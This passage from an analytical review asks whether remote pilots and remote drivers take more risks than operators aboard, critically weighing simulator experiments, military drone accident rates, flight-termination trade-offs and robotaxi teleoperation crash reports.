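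Writers often mention shared fate in studies that do not test it. In *Assessing Situation Awareness in Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations*, Cuevas and Aguiar (2017) list the lack of shared fate among the differences between remote and cockpit crews, citing a 2006 work by Tvaryanas. They also list risk perception and risk-taking behaviour among the factors that might affect a mission, but they chose flying skill, teamwork and gaming experience for their experiment.

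Eight two-person crews, recruited from a university programme in uncrewed aircraft, searched a simulated harbour for a vessel and had to deal with an emergency such as an oil leak or engine failure. Observers scored each crew on behaviour that suggests awareness of the situation. Average scores ranged from 28% for problem solving to 58% for sharing cues. Experience of piloting crewed aircraft correlated (0.56) with higher scores for crew resource management, which means making good use of the people and equipment available. With so few crews and so many possible correlations to check, this result would need to be repeated before anyone relied on it. Even if it holds, it concerns teamwork, and a well-coordinated crew may still agree to take a large risk.

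### Pilots and gamers facing dangerous decisions

An experiment at the University of Liverpool varied the danger to the aircraft, but not to the operator. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues recruited 15 professional pilots, 15 private pilots, 15 video gamers and 15 people with no flying or gaming experience for *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Operators’ Accuracy and Confidence of Decisions*. All 60 watched a 33-minute recording of a simulated cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool and acted as its supervisor.

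The recording stopped for 21 decisions, seven at each of three levels of danger. Participants had 45 seconds to pick one of three options, which always included leaving the aircraft to its automation and taking manual control. They then rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 10. Two experts in flying uncrewed aircraft had identified the best option for each decision in advance.

| Danger to the aircraft | Best answers chosen, out of 7 | Average confidence, out of 10 | Correlation between a person's confidence and being right |
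|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.1 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 5.3 | 8.0 | 0.23 |
| High | 4.3 | 7.5 | 0.07 |

When danger was high, participants made more mistakes and lost a little confidence. Their confidence was also almost useless as a guide to whether they were right. A remote supervisor who can't tell their good decisions from their bad ones has little reason to stop and check. But the researchers used danger to make decisions harder, so the results may reflect difficulty rather than a reaction to danger itself.

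The groups differed more in confidence than in accuracy. Professional pilots averaged 8.6 out of 10 for confidence, gamers 8.2, private pilots 7.6 and the inexperienced group 7.0. Accuracy ranged from 13.5 best answers out of 21 for the inexperienced group to 15.7 for the professionals, and the differences were not statistically significant. With 15 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about one standard deviation or more between two groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for pilots.

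Wheatcroft and colleagues see gamers as possible recruits, partly because gamers' confidence was still related to their accuracy when danger was high. The correlation at that level was 0.27 for gamers and 0.04 for professional pilots, but the statistical test showed no reliable evidence that danger affected the groups differently. A stronger argument for recruiting gamers is that they performed about as well as pilots overall, although the task did not involve flying the aircraft.

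The paper also reports much greater confidence in leaving the automation in control (38.3) than in taking over manually (16.3). It links this to automation bias, the tendency to trust automation without checking it adequately. But these figures appear to be totals over different numbers of decisions, because for nearly every group the manual and automated scores add up to the score for all seven decisions at that level of danger. If everyone had the same split, it would have to be two manual decisions and five automated ones to keep the averages within the ten-point scale. Average confidence would then be about equal at high danger (7.4 for manual decisions and 7.5 for automated ones) and higher for manual decisions at low danger (8.6 against 7.8), so the apparent preference for automation would disappear.

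A wrong choice in this experiment could come from misjudging a danger or from not understanding the aircraft, so the results are relevant to both risk perception and information. They provide little evidence about risk tolerance, because the participants were looking for the best answer and had nothing to gain by accepting a risk. Nobody was aboard, so the results cannot be used to compare cockpit and remote pilots.

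*Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, the later UNSW Canberra review, nevertheless cites the paper as the source of its suggestion about shared fate and aggressive manoeuvring. The suggestion may be right, but this experiment could not have established it, because none of the participants manoeuvred an aircraft.

### Choosing how low to fly

Risk tolerance is easier to study when pilots can choose how close to come to a hazard. In *Understanding Risk-Taking Propensity*, Ebrahim, Molesworth and Molloy (2023) studied 100 members of the general population and 17 pilots. Both groups filled in questionnaires about personality and risk, but only the pilots flew a simulator.

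According to Flight Safety Australia's *As you do*, the pilots played a new employee who had to fly from Orange to Bathurst in New South Wales, inspect an unsealed runway and return. The simulator represented a Diamond DA40, a single-engine light aircraft, and had a wide curved screen for the view outside. The weather was clear, and there were no emergencies. Without telling the pilots, the researchers used height during the inspection as a measure of risk-taking. Under visual flight rules, the minimum height over unpopulated areas is 500 feet.

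Pilots scored higher than the public on thrill and adventure seeking, and on self-control over risk. In the simulator, pilots whose questionnaires suggested a greater appetite for risk flew higher than those who seemed more cautious. Ebrahim and colleagues found that two questionnaire scores, one for risk and one for openness to experience, accounted for 64% of the differences in the pilots' risky behaviour. Flying experience did not seem to explain how much risk they took.

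Ebrahim explains this by suggesting that some people take risks impulsively while others calculate them, and that pilots who enjoy risk may be good at controlling it. That is plausible, but the 64% figure comes from only 17 pilots. They completed seven questionnaires, several of which produce more than one score, and with so many possible predictors, a pair could match the pilots' flying well by chance. The two accounts also differ on the measure, which is the lowest height reached in the conference abstract and the average height in the magazine.

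Height is an imperfect measure of risk tolerance. A pilot who flies lower gets a better look at the runway, so some pilots who stayed high may have been less thorough, and some who went low may have judged it safe in clear weather. The researchers would need the pilots' own estimates of the danger to separate their perception of risk from their tolerance for it.

The study does show that pilots who are equally safe physically can choose quite different heights. Immediate danger cannot explain that variation, because nobody faced any. The pilots may have brought habits from real aircraft into the simulator, or wanted to look professional. Remote pilots with a cockpit background could have the same habits, which would make them poor subjects for studying how people behave when they have never been at risk aboard an aircraft they were flying.

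### From the simulator to the air

A simulator also removes personal danger, so comparing the same pilots in a simulator and in real flight seems a practical substitute for the ideal experiment. In *Comparing Multimodal Pilot Pitch Control Behavior Between Simulated and Real Flight*, Zaal, Pool and colleagues had seven pilots raise and lower an aircraft's nose to follow a target while correcting for disturbances. The pilots did this in a real aircraft and in a simulator with four different motion settings.

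Zaal and colleagues had the same pilots do the same task in a real aircraft and a simulator, a strength that most research on remote pilots lacks. But they wanted to improve simulator motion, so they studied how the pilots used the controls. They did not measure fear or give the pilots a risk to accept or refuse. Because a simulator only partly reproduces an aircraft's motion, the two settings also differed in the information pilots received, not just in danger.

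To test whether fear makes pilots cautious, a researcher would have to record both a sign of arousal, such as heart rate, and the pilot's decision to continue or turn back. If pilots' hearts beat faster in the air than at a remote station but they turned back at the same point in both, fear would look less important. Fear would look more important if the pilots who reacted most strongly also turned back earliest, though some of them might have done so because they noticed more signs of trouble.

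The table grades the main experiments against the ideal test. None of them changes the participants' danger on its own.

| Experiment | People whose results count | What differed | Personal danger | Evidence mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robuffo Giordano and colleagues | 12 novices | Motion of the cabin | None | Information |
| Williams | Participants with differing flight experience | Sensory cues and automation | None | Information |
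| Cuevas and Aguiar | 8 two-person crews | Flying, teamwork and gaming experience | None | Information |
| Wheatcroft and colleagues | 60 people in four groups | Danger to the aircraft, and people's background | None | Perception and information |
| Ebrahim and colleagues | 17 pilots in the simulator | Questionnaire scores | None | Tolerance |
| Zaal and colleagues | 7 pilots | Simulator or aircraft, and motion settings | In the aircraft only | Control technique |

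A better design would put pilots in a real cockpit, a simulated cockpit and a remote control station, and give them the same decision in each. Suppose that 30% continued into bad weather in the real cockpit, 40% in the simulated one and 55% at the control station. Pilots are safe in both the simulator and the control station, so the 15-point gap between those two would have to come from the displays, the delay or something else about remote control. The 10-point gap between the two cockpits would reflect danger and anything the simulator failed to reproduce. An improved simulator could show how much of that gap was due to danger.

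## Do accident records show remote pilots taking more risks?

Accident records cover real losses of aircraft, which a simulator can't reproduce. For most of their history, uncrewed aircraft have crashed much more often than crewed ones. Greater risk-taking by remote pilots could explain the difference, but so could unreliable engines or confusing controls.

### How wide is the gap?

Hobbs collected the historical accident figures in his 2016 chapter. In the early 2000s, some types of uncrewed aircraft had accidents at 30 to 300 times the rate of general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying. The US Army later reported about 11 times as many accidents per hour for its uncrewed aircraft as for its crewed ones. The Army acknowledged that even this figure may be too low because many uncrewed mishaps went unreported.

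In *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a set of slides on incident reports, Hobbs considers counts of destroyed aircraft more reliable because a crash is harder to leave out or define differently. In 2015, the US Air Force lost MQ-9 Reapers at about ten times the rate of its crewed aircraft. Hobbs also gives a rate for general aviation and a rough one for small drones.

| Uncrewed aircraft | Rate per 100,000 hours | Crewed comparison | Rate per 100,000 hours | Ratio |
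|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, accidents | 49.3 | US Army crewed aircraft | 4.4 | 11 |
| US Customs and Border Protection MQ-9s, accidents, 2006–2010 | 53 | General aviation | 7 | 8 |
| Small remotely piloted aircraft, accidents | about 300 | General aviation | 7 | 43 |
| US Air Force MQ-9s, aircraft destroyed, 2015 | 4.0 | US Air Force crewed aircraft | 0.41 | 10 |

The Customs rate comes from relatively few flying hours, so one or two crashes more or fewer could have changed it a lot. The early range compares uncrewed aircraft with general aviation, while the 2015 ratio compares them with the Air Force's own crewed fleet and counts only destroyed aircraft, so the two figures don't show that the gap shrank from 300 times to ten.

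The result can even reverse depending on which crewed aircraft is used for comparison. In the 2011 fiscal year, the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft had 13 Class A mishaps, or 3.8 per 100,000 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A Class A mishap is one that destroys an aircraft, kills or permanently disables somebody, or costs more than a set threshold, now $2.5 million. An Air Force analyst said the rate was lower than the F-16 fighter's. Part of the difference may come from the definition, because repairs to an expensive fighter reach the threshold sooner than repairs to a Predator.

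Later figures are mostly counts, not rates. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* reports that the Air Force averaged 7.2 Class A mishaps a year with the MQ-9 between fiscal 2015 and 2021 and lost nearly 4.6 of the aircraft a year. The Air Force has not updated its public MQ-9 record since. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports 87 Class A mishaps for all uncrewed types from 2018 to August 2025, about 11 a year. In fiscal 2023 the MQ-9 had 10 Class A and Class B mishaps (Class B is the next category down), more than any other Air Force type, according to Air Force Times (2024).

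Uncrewed mishaps have become rarer. The Air Force had recorded only three uncrewed Class A mishaps for 2025 by 5 August. But its total for crewed and uncrewed aircraft also fell that year, to the lowest number in a decade. By late May 2026 the preliminary combined rate per flying hour was the lowest this decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. Without separate flying hours for crewed and uncrewed aircraft, the figures cannot show whether the tenfold gap of 2015 has closed.

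### The same rate from different pilots

Suppose an air force loses 0.4 crewed aircraft and 4.0 uncrewed aircraft per 100,000 flight hours. The table gives two invented breakdowns of the uncrewed losses by cause.

| Cause of loss | Crewed | Uncrewed, with equally cautious pilots | Uncrewed, with bolder pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Mistakes in handling the aircraft or reading displays | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
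| Pilot knowingly accepts too much risk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Bolder pilots cause four times as many losses by accepting too much risk, but the total is the same because slightly fewer losses come from equipment failures and handling mistakes. If the bolder pilots became as cautious as the crewed ones, the rate would drop only to 3.7, still more than nine times the crewed rate. A tenfold gap is therefore poor evidence that remote pilots take more risks, and a fall in the total would be poor evidence that they had become more careful.

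Accident records also leave out pilots who took a risk and didn't crash. To measure willingness to take risks, a researcher would need to know how often remote and onboard pilots met doubtful weather and how often each group kept flying. Some of the extra losses might be justified, since a remote pilot has less to lose in a crash and can reasonably accept a higher chance of one.

### What else brings aircraft down?

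Hobbs attributes part of the higher accident rate to components that regulators have not certified as meeting aviation standards, and to a lack of backups if they fail.

In 2024 a Reaper lost its propeller over the Mediterranean. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* reports that an inquiry led by Rick Schuessler traced the crash to a coupling that had stopped connecting the propeller to the engine. The manufacturer thought a retaining ring had probably failed. Such rings had a history of excessive wear, and this one was about halfway through its permitted 3,000 flying hours. Schuessler could not confirm that the ring had failed because the wreckage was unrecoverable. A more cautious pilot could not have restored thrust once the propeller had come loose.

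Controls cause other accidents. One pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues about shutting down the engine by mistake while hurrying to lower the landing gear, because the two controls were next to each other. On NASA's Ikhana research aircraft, a pilot needed seven steps with a trackball to answer a routine request from air traffic control, a task that takes one step in a cockpit. Another remote pilot apparently didn't know that the aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed.

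Remote crews can also hand an aircraft from one control station to another in flight, so the settings at both have to match. During one handover on the ground, the first station had the engine at idle and the parking brake on, while the second had the brake off and the power at 80%. The engine revved up and the aircraft jumped its chocks. Control delay makes such problems harder to correct. These problems can occur even if remote pilots care as much about avoiding a crash as pilots on board do.

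Combat losses do not belong in an accident rate. In June, The Washington Times (2026) reported that 28 Reapers had been lost in the war with Iran and that Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down 17 drones over nine years. According to Task & Purpose, Air Force accident reports since 2021 cover 12 Reapers lost outside combat. Investigators blamed mechanical failures for some of these losses and pilots' mistakes for others.

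Published totals sometimes combine the two kinds of loss. Air & Space Forces Magazine linked the war to the destruction of 14 Air Force aircraft in 2026 through late May, while the newspaper counted twice as many Reapers alone. The two publications must have used different counting rules or dates. Commanders and governments, not pilots, decide whether to send drones within range of missiles.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a Predator commander named Montgomery called it "unfair" to regard the Predator as especially accident-prone, because his fleet was flying about ten times as many hours as an average F-16 wing in combat. Heavy use can explain a large number of crashes but not a high rate per hour. Montgomery's better argument was that the Predator's rate, then about 6.6 accidents per 100,000 hours, was falling faster than the F-16's had when that fleet was growing.

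### What do accident classifications count as a decision?

Researchers often classify the human causes of accidents with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS. They begin with what the operator did wrong, then work back to the conditions, supervision and organisation behind it. What the operator did wrong may be an error, which includes errors of skill, perception and decision-making, or a violation, which is a departure from the rules.

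Joslin points out that HFACS does not directly account for shared fate. If a pilot flew into a storm because a crash would not hurt them, investigators might therefore record a decision error, just as they would for a pilot who relied on a bad forecast. A violation is closer to deliberate risk-taking, but people also break rules because they consider them pointless or have not understood them.

In a 2006 analysis of 221 US military mishaps, Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable found that human factors in operating the aircraft played a part in 60.2% of cases. Hobbs's range of 30 to 300 times comes from the same analysis. The 60.2% would include a mishap in which a pilot misread a confusing display, so it doesn't measure how often pilots chose to take a risk.

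In *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) used HFACS to look for recurring patterns of error in 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005. If many crews make the same mistake under the same conditions, an unusually bold pilot is an unlikely explanation, and changing those conditions may help more than telling pilots to be careful. But a recurring pattern would not rule out the possibility that pilots take more risks because they are safe on the ground, since all remote pilots share that condition.

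According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the research psychologist Robert Nullmeyer reported that equipment was the main problem in Predator mishaps from 1997 to 2006, but that human error accounted for 83% of more recent ones. The main difficulties were gaps in skill and knowledge, attention focused too narrowly, and poor coordination between crew members, rather than a willingness to accept danger.

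The share of mishaps caused by human error can also rise without people making more mistakes. Suppose that equipment causes 70 mishaps and people cause 30. If engineers cut the equipment mishaps to 6 and people still cause 30, the human share rises from 30% to 83%. But Nullmeyer also said that the overall mishap rate was rising, so Predator crews may have been making more mistakes. If so, they may have been taking more risks, or they may have been less skilled.

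Commercial drone pilots also blame decisions, though less specifically. *Working under the Shadow of Drones* (2023) reports that 75 of them, answering questionnaires, considered poor awareness of the situation, decision errors and skill errors the main human causes of mishaps. They also complained about equipment, with 52% mentioning menus that were hard to understand and 47% a lack of feedback from the system. These are opinions about causes, not findings from investigations. Some of these pilots work close enough to their drones to be hit by one, so they may share more of the danger than a Reaper pilot does.

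### Tone and choice in crash transcripts

Joslin uses more direct evidence, writing that accident reports show a "somewhat laissez-faire and disconnected attitude" among remote pilots, which has led to unnecessary high-risk manoeuvres. He illustrates this with extracts from three US military transcripts but doesn't identify the accidents.

In one extract, a crew member says that they are "in the soup", meaning in thick cloud, and that they don't know what the aircraft is doing, then reports that they have crashed. In another, somebody calls out "Hang on! Hang on!" and reports that the aircraft is spinning. That person doesn't sound detached. Both crews were already in serious trouble when they spoke, so their words are evidence of how they reacted, but not of whether they had chosen to accept a risk beforehand.

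The remaining extract fits Joslin's argument better. Someone complains that the aircraft is "climbing like a pig" and says, "Boy, this is going to be tight," before it falls. The speaker evidently expected a narrow margin while the aircraft was still flying. But the extract does not show how the crew got into that position. They may have passed up a safer route, or had no better way to recover from an earlier mistake.

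A casual tone could also be a professional habit, and a remark such as "Okay, interesting" may sound callous mainly because the listener knows that nobody was aboard. To find out, researchers would need complete recordings of remote and cockpit crews in similar emergencies. Listeners who did not know which crews were remote could then rate how concerned each crew sounded.

Pilots' accounts of their decisions are more useful than accident records. In the research described in Hobbs's slides, 23 participants recalled 90 incidents in small discussion groups. Hobbs sorted the problems they mentioned into 12 categories, including link quality, controls and displays, and weather. Risk-taking was not one of them, but the groups were asked about hazards and errors, and people may not think of a risk they chose to take as a hazard or an error.

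One pilot quoted in Hobbs's chapter flew an aircraft with a safety procedure that turned it towards home whenever it lost its link. The repeated turns were using too much fuel, so the pilot deliberately reset the timer to start the procedure only after an outage almost as long as the whole mission. That could be a sign of high risk tolerance, because it nearly disabled a safety measure to keep the mission going. The pilot may also have judged that repeated turns and wasted fuel were the greater danger.

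Another pilot was more cautious when taking over an aircraft from a colleague. The colleague had set it to tolerate a lost link for three hours while it circled, and it had lost its link by the time the relief pilot arrived. The relief pilot did not want an aircraft whose position and behaviour were unknown, though accepting it posed no physical danger to anyone at the control station. Two anecdotes cannot establish how remote pilots usually behave, but both describe a choice and the reasons for it, unlike the crash transcripts.

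### Losses that the owner accepts

Much of the willingness to lose an uncrewed aircraft comes from the organisation that owns it. In Norway, for example, the military's aviation safety manual permits a risk of airworthiness accidents up to 10,000 times greater for uncrewed aircraft than for crewed military helicopters, according to *Military unmanned aerial vehicle operations through the lens of a high-reliability system* (Steen, Håheim-Saers and Aukland, 2023).

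An airworthiness accident results from the condition of the aircraft, such as a failed engine, rather than a pilot's decision, such as entering a storm. The manual could allow drones up to 10,000 times as many of these accidents per flying hour as crewed helicopters. To use invented figures, if the limit for a helicopter were one in ten million hours, the limit for a drone could be one in a thousand. This ratio is the most the military will accept, and nobody has shown that Norwegian drones crash 10,000 times as often.

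The average drone crash would have to do one ten-thousandth of the harm of a helicopter crash for the expected harm per hour to be the same. That ratio is conceivable if the drone weighs a couple of kilograms and the helicopter is full of soldiers, but it would be very hard to justify for a Reaper-sized aircraft flying over a town.

Steen and colleagues call the difference a critical safety issue. They add that the Norwegian Air Force both regulates and operates military drones, so it sets the standards and benefits when they are looser. They found no rules on rest for military drone pilots. Without such rules, an employer could let a pilot become exhausted, and the pilot's poor decisions could then look like personal recklessness.

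US Air Force rules also treat crewed and remotely piloted aircraft differently. Crews must make a test flight after an engine change in most crewed aircraft but not in an MQ-9, according to Task & Purpose. One MQ-9 that had no test flight after an engine change later crashed, although investigators found no evidence that the change had damaged the wire that caused the crash. The exemption shows that the Air Force tolerates more equipment risk with the MQ-9, regardless of its pilots' attitudes to risk.

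The owner of an attritable aircraft plans for losses. Suppose a backup system costs $200,000 per aircraft and would save one aircraft in ten over its lifetime. For a drone worth $1 million, the average saving is $100,000, so if crashes do no other harm, the owner would do better to leave the backup out and replace the drones that crash. If the backup also gave a pilot aboard a one-in-ten chance of avoiding death, it would easily be worth the money. Leaving the backup out of drones would increase their crash rate even if every remote pilot flew as carefully as possible.

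The US Air Force lost many Reapers, but they were not attritable, because it could not replace them cheaply. It tolerated the losses because the missions seemed worth it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*, the service had 182 Reapers at the end of 2025 and about 135 by the following May. Lieutenant General David Tabor told senators that officials were concerned about the losses and wanted to buy back as many as they could. The manufacturer had stopped making that model in 2025, according to The Washington Times.

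Remote pilots learn from such policies what their employer is prepared to lose, so a pilot who presses on with a mission may be obeying the employer rather than feeling safe. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same remote pilots cheap and expensive aircraft with identical displays and compare when they turned back. The pilots would be equally safe with either aircraft, so if price made a large difference, the owner's priorities would explain more of their decisions than personal safety would.

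### When the engine stops

Suppose the engine of a large uncrewed aircraft fails at 10,000 feet near a coast. If the aircraft glides forward 15 feet for every foot it descends, it can travel about 25 nautical miles in still air. An airfield lies 20 miles away, beyond a town, and open sea lies 5 miles away in the other direction. Hobbs lists the remote pilot's options as landing at an airfield, making a controlled landing elsewhere or on water, using a parachute, and deliberately terminating the flight.

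The airfield offers the best chance of saving the aircraft, but a headwind or a misjudged glide could bring it down in the town. Ditching in the sea would probably destroy the aircraft but endanger few people. A parachute would slow the descent, but the pilot could not steer. If the parachute opened at 1,500 feet and the aircraft sank at 20 feet per second, a 20-knot wind would carry it about 2,500 feet sideways before it landed.

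Termination means a controlled crash where the aircraft is least likely to hurt anyone. The pilot should identify suitable sites before take-off. When NASA used Ikhana to monitor wildfires in 2007, planners identified more than 280 sites for an emergency landing or crash. The pilot may still need to check through the camera that the site is clear of people. The pilot must send the commands early, because the aircraft could lose its link as it descends.

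A termination system is itself a hazard. The first loss of a Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft, happened when somebody sent a termination message by mistake. Another time, an operator put a manual down on a keyboard and it pressed keys that armed the termination command, but the operator noticed the countdown in time to stop it. Hobbs and a colleague recommend requiring two different actions to start a termination, with warnings that the crew can both see and hear.

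In this emergency, a pilot aboard might be right to try for the airfield even though a remote pilot should ditch in the sea. Suppose the aircraft is worth 50 units and has an 80% chance of reaching the runway. Falling short would destroy it and do an average of 400 units of harm in the town, so the expected loss from trying is 20% of 450, or 90 units. The expected loss from ditching is 51 units, almost all of it the value of the aircraft, so ditching is the better choice for the remote pilot.

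With a pilot aboard, the calculation must also include the pilot's life, valued at 900 units. If the pilot would die in half of the crashes short of the runway and in a fifth of the ditchings, the expected loss is 180 units for the airfield and 231 for the sea. The airfield is now the better choice, even though it puts the town in more danger.

Because of this difference, Hobbs thinks the "manned mindset" may not transfer to remote flying. A pilot aboard can count a landing that wrecks the aircraft as a success if everyone walks away. With nobody aboard, trying to save the vehicle may only put other people in more danger. It is unclear from Hobbs's wording whether remote pilots will lose the manned mindset or only ought to. But a pilot on the ground who took over an airliner would still have to try to save the people aboard.

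Hobbs lists what information pilots need for flight termination decisions as an open question. Researchers cannot answer it from accident statistics, because an aircraft ditched to protect a town and one lost through recklessness each add one to the annual count of destroyed aircraft. Part of a high loss rate could therefore come from pilots who sacrificed aircraft to keep other people safe.

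## Does the same change appear in remotely operated cars, ships and ground robots?

If being out of danger makes remote pilots bolder, it should also affect people who drive cars, steer ships or operate ground robots from a distance. These vehicles avoid some of the complications of flying, since a car can stop and a ship usually gives its operator minutes to decide. But much of the evidence comes from engineers testing control methods and companies reporting crashes, and neither group set out to measure operators' attitudes to risk.

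### Steering the car or advising it

Automated cars sometimes stop because their software can't handle what is ahead, such as roadworks or a police officer directing traffic. A person at a remote station can then help through remote driving or remote assistance. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definitions of both from SAE, an engineering standards body. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. In remote assistance, the person gives the car information or advice, and its software continues to drive.

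Each form includes several methods. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, describe six.

| Form | Method | What the operator does | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Direct control | Steers and sets the speed | Carries out the commands |
| Remote driving | Shared control | Steers and sets the speed | Overrides unsafe commands |
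| Remote driving | Trajectory guidance | Defines a path and remains responsible for safety | Follows the path |
| Remote assistance | Waypoint guidance | Marks points to pass through | Checks the route and works out how to drive it |
| Remote assistance | Collaborative planning | Picks one of the car's suggested paths | Suggests paths and drives |
| Remote assistance | Perception modification | Corrects what the car has misidentified | Plans and drives |

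Remote driving leaves more room for the operator's own attitude to risk than remote assistance does. A remote driver constantly chooses how fast to go, how close to pass a parked van and when to brake, and each choice can be slightly bolder or more careful. In remote assistance, the car makes most of those choices, but the few left to the operator can still be dangerous. For example, a car may need permission to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, argue that operators should be able to overrule the car in a case like this, but not to send it into a wall. An operator with a high tolerance for risk could still send the car across the line too soon.

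Brecht and colleagues cite studies in which shared control led to fewer collisions than direct control. Software that overrides a dangerous command prevents a crash whether the operator was careless or hadn't seen the obstacle, so these results don't show why remote drivers crash.

### How fast does a remote driver go?

Because of the delay, a remote driver has to go more slowly than a driver aboard to take the same risk. Suppose a driver aboard is travelling at 36 km/h, takes one second to react to a hazard, and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. The car stops in 18.3 metres. If the video and the braking command each take a quarter of a second to arrive, a remote driver with the same reactions needs 23.3 metres. To stop in 18.3 metres, the remote driver would have to slow to 30 km/h. A remote driver doing 33 km/h would look more cautious than the driver aboard but would need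 2.4 metres more to stop.

Missing cues make the comparison harder still. According to Tener and Lanir, remote drivers struggle to judge speed, acceleration, depth and the slope of the road, so a driver going 33 km/h may believe they are going 25 km/h. A researcher comparing remote and onboard driving would therefore need the drivers' estimates of speed and danger, as well as records of their actual speed, braking and distance from the car in front.

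Two experiments by engineers at the Technical University of Munich measured how people drive remotely, but neither tested a driver inside the car for comparison. In *Trajectory Guidance* (Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2024), one experienced operator guided an automated taxi past a construction site on a test track 14 times, with visitors to a public event and a safety driver aboard. The operator was allowed to drive at up to 36 km/h but rarely exceeded 5 km/h. The average speed was 4.1 km/h with a steering wheel and pedals, and 4.3 km/h when the operator marked out a path for the car to follow.

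The planned paths also kept further from obstacles than the steered ones. Majstorovic and colleagues explain that the operator had to plan ahead with a limited view of distant objects. That fits risk compensation, which predicts that people take more care when they know their view is poor. However, the operator completed all seven steered runs before the seven planned ones, so practice could have affected the result. The operator also had passengers and an audience, which may be reason enough to drive at walking pace. The runs show that an operator who is in no physical danger can still be very cautious, but one person at a demonstration is too little evidence of how remote drivers usually behave.

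In the other experiment, reported in *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024), seven experts remotely drove a one-tenth-scale car around a track about 30 metres long. The study compared a steering wheel, a mouse and keyboard, and a touchscreen, but did not compare remote driving with driving from inside a car. Participants finished fastest with the steering wheel, and nobody hit anything. But foam cubes marked the track and the car's top speed was 0.35 metres per second, so a collision would have done almost no damage. The faster times and lack of collisions are therefore not good evidence of how much risk the drivers would take in traffic.

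### Could remote driving feel like a game?

Tener and Lanir showed 14 experts a touchscreen design for remote assistance, with a view of the car from outside, as in many driving games. Three worried that if the work looked like a video game, operators might treat it as one rather than as a dangerous task that calls for care. One of the three had operated an uncrewed ground vehicle in the army, another managed work on remotely operated shuttles and buses, and the third had co-founded a company that develops remote control for automated cars.

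Their experience makes the concern worth taking seriously, but the study didn't test whether the design changed how anyone drove. Participants clicked through a 175-screen prototype during a video call and didn't drive a vehicle. The pictures didn't let them judge the speed of other traffic. The researchers recorded what participants thought of the design.

All the participants also found the outside view helpful, and one said it made her feel more in control. In the earlier drone study by Hing and colleagues, a similar view from behind the aircraft improved performance. A game-like view could therefore make operators take the danger less seriously while keeping them better informed about it. Tener and Lanir suggest that a more realistic display might encourage caution, but they haven't shown that it would.

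They also cite research suggesting that remote drivers are constantly on high alert. This seems to conflict with the idea that operators feel detached, but they may be alert because controlling a car through a screen takes effort, not because they sense danger.

### Crashes with a remote driver

Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis (automated taxis) on real roads when other kinds of help have failed. The company calls this the "final escalation maneuver" in a March 2026 letter quoted in eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*. Staff can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or slower, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

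Tesla has reported three crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, would not move forward, and the safety monitor, an employee riding in the car, asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator in Austin drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.

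Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both Austin crashes happened with a safety monitor in the car but no passengers. *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that the monitor in the fence crash reported minor injuries. If so, the remote operator's driving hurt someone in the car while the operator was in no danger.

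Both operators were driving nearly as fast as Tesla's later letter allows, possibly out of impatience or overconfidence. The published accounts don't make clear what they could see or how late the picture arrived. At 8 mph, a car covers about 1.8 metres in half a second, which could be enough to turn a small misjudgement into a collision. Tesla gave no figures for delay when Senator Edward Markey asked for them. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the operators accepted a risk they recognised or didn't see it.

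The third crash is harder to attribute to boldness. In May 2026, a robotaxi in Houston needed help to leave a dead-end road and went onto a grassy slope. As the operator tried to recover it, the car, moving at 2 mph, hit what Tesla described as a hidden tree stump. The operator was driving slowly but chose to continue across ground that may have been hard to see. A driver aboard could have got out to look, so the remote operator's disadvantage here was a lack of information.

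Crash reports can't show how often remote interventions end in a collision, because interventions that go well don't lead to crash reports. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but that would be true however safe remote driving was. Three crashes would be a rate of 10% if there were 30 interventions, but 0.1% if there were 3,000. The number of interventions is not public. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), and all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions in the latest crash reports, but the crash rate is still unknown.

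### A wrong answer about a school bus

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, relies on remote assistance. It told Senator Markey that it had not used remote driving, according to Electrek. It has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stuck car at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but says nobody has used it outside training. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 Waymo agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. The agents can't watch every car continuously, so much of their influence depends on how they answer requests for help from the cars.

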